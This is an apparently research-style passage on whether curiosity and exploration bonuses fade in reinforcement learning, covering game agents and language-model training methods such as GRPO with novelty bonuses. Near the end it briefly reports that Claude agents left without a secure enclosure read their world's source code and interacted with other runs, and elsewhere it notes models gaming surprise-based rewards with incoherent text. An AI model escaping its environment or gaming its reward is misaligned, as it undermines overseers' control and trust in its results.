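An agent can therefore generate its own supply of new things to learn, even with no outside world to explore. This challenges the claim that novelty must run out. But the standard network's failure suggests that a reward that is endless in theory may be hard to collect in practice. The agent also had no task, so the experiment doesn't show whether interactivity would distract an agent from one.

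### Learning progress over a long life

The interactivity reward is similar to a learning-progress bonus, which rewards each drop in prediction error. Such bonuses last as long as the agent has something left to learn, so their total depends on how much there is to learn.

The learning-progress bonuses for any one subject add up to the first error minus the last. If the error falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.3, and finally to 0.25, the bonuses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, which total 0.75. However slowly the agent learns, the total for one subject can never exceed its starting error. In a world with a fixed number of subjects, the total bonus is therefore finite, unlike that of the standard count-based bonus.

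In an open world, let L(T) be the number of learnable subjects the agent has started by step T. If the starting error is at most 1, the average bonus is at most L(T)/T. This is another growth condition, but it counts subjects instead of states. A billion patterns of lights may amount to one subject, and an agent that has learned how switches work would earn no further bonus from them. I think learning progress is therefore the better design for a bonus meant to fade when the agent has no more to learn.

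Forgetting weakens this guarantee too. Suppose an agent reduces its error on a subject from 1 to 0.2, and the error rises to 0.7 while the agent studies something else. Getting the error back down to 0.2 earns another 0.5 in bonus, and the agent can repeat the cycle. If the designer subtracted the rise in error from the bonus, the cycle would earn no net bonus, but this requires testing the agent on subjects it isn't studying.

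Bonuses based on learning can also be slow to fade for things an agent can't learn to predict. Mantiuk and colleagues gave one agent an information-gain bonus in a grid with slippery ice, where moves had partly random results. Over 10,000 steps, it explored more thoroughly than agents with other rewards, but it also kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into lava and died. When the agent was also rewarded for control over its surroundings, it discovered more states per death.

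Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition of what would have to continue. They call a system open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t,T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the item at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The definition has two parts:

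- **Novelty:** for an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always a later item that is harder to predict than the current one.
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history always makes a given future item easier to predict.

A television showing uniform static stops being novel once the observer has learned the odds. One that switches between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, too difficult for a mouse, and entirely predictable for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace.

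The definition of an open-ended world doesn't guarantee that learning-progress bonuses last forever. Suppose the error is ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 1/T + 1/t. It rises with T and falls with t, so the system passes both tests. But each further observation lowers the error by only about 1/t², and the drops add up to at most 1, so the agent's average bonus goes to zero even though the world stays open-ended.

Forgetting can also end open-endedness while raising a novelty bonus. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full and they forget what a derivative is, they can no longer follow the article on the chain rule, so the series stops being learnable and is no longer open-ended for them. A novelty bonus would rise, because the forgotten articles would seem new.

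### Long runs in open-ended games

Researchers often study exploration in games that generate their worlds instead of using a fixed map. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Craftax Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The player gathers resources, makes tools and earns points for achievements such as crafting a stone pickaxe. The agents explored for 5 million steps without guidance from the task reward. A separate policy learned to play from the resulting model of the world.

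With the best bonus, a simple prediction error, that policy scored 51 per cent as high as an agent trained on the task throughout. Keller and colleagues then gave the agents 500,000 steps of practice on the task. The agent that had explored with the Never Give Up bonus scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one that started from scratch. A new agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

These results show that curiosity can be useful in a varied world, but scores don't measure whether the bonus was fading. The most successful design is also poor evidence for fading, because the episodic part of its bonus is designed to restart. In this version, the agent trained on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the bonus compared each moment only with earlier moments in the same sequence.

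Another result suggests that the agents still had plenty to learn after 5 million steps. When Keller and colleagues gave the task policy much more practice inside the learned model, it adapted worse to the real game. They suspect the model was accurate for familiar situations but poor for those needed for further progress.

The Crafter experiments fall well short of an open world. Their five million steps are about a hundredth of a standard random network distillation run in Montezuma's Revenge. Crafter generates new maps, but from a small set of materials, creatures and tools, and it has only 22 achievements. An agent that generalised well should eventually predict a new map almost as well as an old one.

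Much larger generated worlds also seem to run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a 3D environment with 25 billion possible task variants and concentrated on those it could still learn from. For a human observer, the novelty of what the agent could do began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in both the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They expect the same of POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, once the agents can handle every terrain its settings allow.

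This is the best support for the sceptic's point about generalisation, since the 25 billion variants contained far fewer than 25 billion surprises. It is indirect, though, because it concerns a human observer's surprise at the agent's abilities, not a bonus the agent received. A larger network or a richer set of tasks might also have postponed the plateau.

Minecraft and NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels, are closer to open worlds, but well-known results from them provide little evidence about whether bonuses fade. Voyager, an agent that learned to make advanced tools in Minecraft, used a language model to propose tasks and stored the skills it acquired. It learned without updating a network's parameters, so it had no policy for a bonus to train. Henaff and colleagues recorded their bonus curves on small MiniHack tasks built with NetHack's software rather than on the full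 game.

A more informative experiment would run for billions of steps and log the bonus alongside the number of distinct states visited, using several fixed definitions of a state. Plotting the number of states against time on logarithmic axes would show the growth exponent. Researchers could compare an agent that maximises the bonus with one that pursues only the task, to measure how much the bonus raises the rate of discovery.

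Even a long slowdown might not last, because new abilities can open up new places. Mantiuk and colleagues give the example of a child who learns to walk and can then reach rooms that were out of range. An agent that has explored a whole island may seem to have lost its bonus for good, but the bonus could return once it learns to build a boat. Other learning agents could also renew the bonus, since they keep changing their behaviour in response to each other. A fixed single-player game can't test this, however long it runs.

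## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Nearly all the agents described so far play games or move through simulated rooms. The most capable AI systems today are language models, and it isn't publicly known whether their developers train them with exploration bonuses. Researchers have published several ways to do this, but tested them on much smaller models.

### Training on answers that a program can check

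A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it on mathematics, developers give it a question with a known answer, let it write out its reasoning, and have a program compare its final answer with the known one. The reward is typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program follows fixed rules, and *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives Math-Verify as an example.

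A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the sparse-reward problem again, but a model trained on a huge amount of text starts with a far better chance of earning a reward than a random player of Montezuma's Revenge.

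### Why the variety of answers collapses

GRPO gives all the correct answers in a group the same advantage, whatever reasoning led to them. Suppose the model reaches the right answer by one method in 60 per cent of its attempts and by another in 5 per cent. Training then reinforces the common method twelve times as often, so the model uses it more and more and eventually stops using the other. That does no harm on this question, but the rare method may be the only one that works on a different question.

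Researchers measure the damage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model with a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. If training cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, pass@256 falls to about 23 per cent, while the single-attempt score falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Trained models often score higher than the original model when k is small but lower when k is large.

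Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that the loss begins during training. Using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they compared every answer a model gave during training with an equal number of answers from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer of them. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved. The task reward gives no direction on those questions, so the narrowing must have spread from the ones it had solved.

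### Entropy terms and novelty bonuses

An older remedy is an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. Unlike a novelty bonus, it doesn't depend on what the model has seen before. A model that splits its probability evenly among the same tokens gets the same entropy reward the millionth time as the first, so the term doesn't fade with experience. It also encourages randomness everywhere, including where there is nothing to discover.

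Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use a bonus that falls between the two: the average surprisal of the tokens the model writes, −log π, where π is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is about 0.33 whichever it writes, but the surprisal is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. Dai and colleagues argue that their bonus, unlike an entropy term, can therefore treat a confident mistake differently from an unusual success.

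Rewarding surprise differs less from rewarding entropy than it seems to, because the average surprise over the two tokens, 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, is the entropy. For a single choice like this one, training on surprise alone would, on average, push the model in the same direction as training on entropy. The method is more selective because a cap ties the bonus to the task reward.

### Four published bonuses

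Two other papers adapted bonuses that earlier sections described for games. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) started from random network distillation, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) based its bonus on the model's internal representations. The table compares all four methods to GRPO without a bonus.

| Source | What earns a bonus | Limits on the bonus | Model | Result |
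|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A response the model found improbable | Capped by the task reward; weight annealed | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Average on four maths tests rose from 48.2 to 50.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | A response that a predictor network handles badly | Wrong answers only | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 80.8% to 82.5% |
| Song and colleagues | A final answer the model has rarely given to that question | At most 1 before weighting | Llama 3.1, 8 billion; Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Refined versions had higher pass@k on nearly every measure from k = 1 to 32 |
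| Tuyls and colleagues | A response unlike others in its group | Always below 1 before weighting | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | On a hard maths contest, 80 attempts did as well as 256 |

In the method of Dai and colleagues, the total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the task reward, B is the average surprise, α scales it, κ sets the cap and ω is the bonus weight. With κ = 2 and ω = 1, a wrong answer that earns −1 can't rise above −0.5, however surprising it is. If wrong answers earn 0, the cap is 0 and they get no bonus.

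Their experiments support annealing. With a constant weight, the average score was 48.2, no better than without a bonus. Two schedules that lowered the weight gradually scored 48.7 and 49.7, and the best result came from keeping the weight high early on and then dropping it abruptly. The differences are small and come from one model, but they fit the sceptical view that a bonus is useful early and unhelpful later.

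Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that shrinks without a schedule. They trained several estimators of future reward on different samples of the data and rewarded the model where the estimators disagreed. The average disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on unfamiliar questions. This is direct evidence that a bonus can fade through learning in a language model.

The bonus of Gao and colleagues has less reason to fade. For a wrong answer, it is

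(predictor's output − target's output)² / running standard deviation of the error

An initial version gave a bonus at every token, but performance dropped severely. The predictor trained on the partial text up to each token, and five responses produced 2,434 of these. Every response contributes short partial texts but only long responses contribute long ones, so the predictor trained mostly on openings. A revised version gives one bonus per complete response and adds it after computing the advantage, so that a correct answer isn't marked down for being less novel.

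Once the model reliably answers a question correctly, that question no longer earns a bonus. But on a question it never solves, every response still qualifies for the bonus, and dividing by the running standard deviation can cancel much of the fading, as it can in Atari games. The bonus may therefore last longest on questions the model keeps failing.

Counting visits is harder, because almost every long piece of reasoning is unique. Dai and colleagues tried sorting responses into cells by their content and counting how many fell in each, but most landed in the same or neighbouring cells. Song and colleagues count only final answers. Their bonus, before weighting, is

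min(1, 1/√N)

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Even with a large number of samples, the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so this is a small, fixed world of the kind in which a count-based bonus fades. It may not fade far in a short run, though. If the model samples a question 800 times and divides its attempts evenly among 50 answers, the bonus for each answer falls only to 0.25. If it gives the same answer every time, the bonus for that answer falls to about 0.035.

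This simple version improved performance in training but not consistently on new questions. Song and colleagues suspect that it made the models return too often to answers already found to be wrong. A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once the model has given an answer more than four times. They also exclude the final answer's tokens from the training update, so that the model doesn't learn to collect the bonus by attaching odd answers to its usual reasoning.

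Tuyls and colleagues use essentially the E3B formula, with a group of responses in place of an episode:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where h is the average of the model's internal activations over a response, and Σ summarises these averages for the whole group. Eight identical responses earn about 1/8 each, while eight completely unrelated ones earn nearly 1 each. Nothing carries over to the next group, so a response the model has written a thousand times can earn as much as one it has never written. Familiarity therefore doesn't make this bonus fade.

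*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies an exploration bonus, with a weight of 0.1, to tasks without checkable answers. It also converts the bonuses to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each lies from the mean. If the responses in a batch are nearly alike, this conversion enlarges the small differences between their bonuses and can keep the bonus influential.

A version of the noisy-television problem also occurs in language. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its score on measures of lexical surprise by writing incoherent text. In mathematics, a program that checks answers limits this problem, but many tasks have no such program.

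### What the leading developers disclose

Researchers at Tencent, Kuaishou, Meta and Microsoft wrote or co-wrote the papers on these four methods, so large companies are interested. But the trained models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results don't show that any company uses such a bonus in its main products.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more about its training than most developers. Song and colleagues cite its reasoning work as an example of how well rewarding only the correctness of the final answer can work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full reward functions for their leading models, and none seems to have said publicly whether those functions include an exploration bonus.

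Developers of leading models might manage without an exploration bonus. They can choose more varied questions or sample more randomly, and a gain of two points on a small model may disappear on a large one. But the bonuses take fairly little compute, and a developer that found one useful would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. It is therefore unclear whether leading models have a curiosity bonus that could fade or persist.

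### Curiosity inside the context window

A language model can also learn without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Its predictions often improve as its context window, the text it can take into account at once, fills with relevant examples. Exploration of this kind can happen long after training has ended, when no bonus weight is left to anneal.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether in-context learning could supply a curiosity reward. They trained a sequence model to predict observations in many sample environments, then froze it. A separate policy chose what to observe and earned a reward when an observation improved the frozen model's later predictions. They computed the reward by comparing how well the model predicted the rest of the sequence with that observation in its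 context and with it masked.

They proved that no reward computed from finitely many of these predictions can match the expected information gain in every environment, because successive observations are linked. An agent that sees it is in a kitchen can predict that it will be in or near a kitchen a moment later, and it is rewarded as if it had learned something, even if it has learned nothing new about how the house works.

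Rewarding a policy for better predictions works better when each result depends only on the agent's query and a hidden rule, as in the code-breaking game Mastermind. The error in the reward then shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. In Mastermind and two other tests with noise, the policy rewarded for better predictions did well, while one rewarded for surprise did worse than one that chose at random.

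The comparison with a policy trained without a curiosity reward matters more for the sceptical case. In one test, the agent had to estimate an unknown function by choosing where to measure it, and some regions were much noisier than others. Elmoznino and colleagues trained one policy on the task score alone. It also chose informative measurements, and its final estimates were as good as those of the policies trained with a curiosity reward. The task score measured how well the agent had learned the function, so exploring was bound to help. Many practical tasks are similar, however. For example, an agent that has to fix a program must usually find out what is wrong with it first.

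Elmoznino and colleagues note that in-context learning improves predictions less and less as the context grows, and that the context window has a fixed size. The rewards for learning should therefore shrink over a long session. But a new session starts with an empty context, and a policy that learned to begin by gathering information will do so again.

### Language-model agents without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they have no task. They connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with cubes, a rock, a ring and several high platforms. Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. The first message to each was "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

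The agents climbed, built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Six of them discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known was possible. The agents recorded such findings in text files, which later proved useful. When Cloos and colleagues asked agents to put as many objects as possible on the highest platform, those with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

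One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it reviewed its list of earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't on the list. A count-based bonus would also encourage choosing new shapes, but this agent did so by consulting written notes, and its parameters never changed.

The prompt described the agent as curious and easily bored, which is an obvious alternative explanation, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This doesn't rule out the prompt entirely, because the agents still had a note template with instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, and they still received an automatic reply encouraging them to continue.

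The model, or the software around it, made a larger difference. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 group spent more time resting or editing files. Not every capable language model, therefore, keeps exploring when left alone.

Even the Claude agents became less active after a few hours in long sessions, and often fell into idle loops. Cloos and colleagues found that it helped to start a new session every hour, carrying over the notes and restoring the island to its original state. The agents may have run out of interesting things to do, but language models can also behave poorly when their context gets very long, so the idling is weak evidence that curiosity fades.

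A mistaken note can also end exploration. One agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and that it shouldn't waste time on it. In 30 hours it never reached a raised platform, though the other twelve agents recorded a jumping technique that worked. It stopped exploring the heights too early, much as an agent whose bonus shrinks too fast can be left with a wrong belief about a slot machine.

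In early runs without a secure enclosure, undirected exploration sometimes led agents beyond the island. They read the source code that defined their world, or came across other runs and began interacting with them. Cloos and colleagues then cut off access to everything except the island.

None of this shows that the agents valued novelty for its own sake, because exploring carried no penalty and they had no other task to give up for it. Cloos and colleagues also don't identify what produced the behaviour. It could have come from an exploration bonus in training, imitation of human writing, or training on tasks that reward trying things out.

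### Exploration that never needed a bonus

The last possibility is a serious problem for the sceptical case. In the two-lever example, A always gives 5 and B gives either 8 or 0. If each training session has ten pulls and a new lever B, an agent trained only on the payoff learns to try B first. Even with the bonus weight at zero throughout, it will do this in its thousandth session just as it did in its first, because B is new each time.

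Suppose a second agent had an exploration bonus early in training, which the designer annealed to zero. If this agent also learns the best policy for the task, it behaves exactly like the first agent, which never had a bonus. Both explore at the start of every session, so exploration doesn't necessarily fade when the bonus does.

Both agents explore as a means to an end, so they should explore less when exploring has greater drawbacks. Even after training, a developer can change an agent's instructions, shorten its sessions or let it keep notes. If lever B stayed the same from one session to the next and the agent had recorded what the lever gives, the agent would have no reason to test it again. How long such an agent keeps exploring depends on what it remembers and how much of its world is still new.
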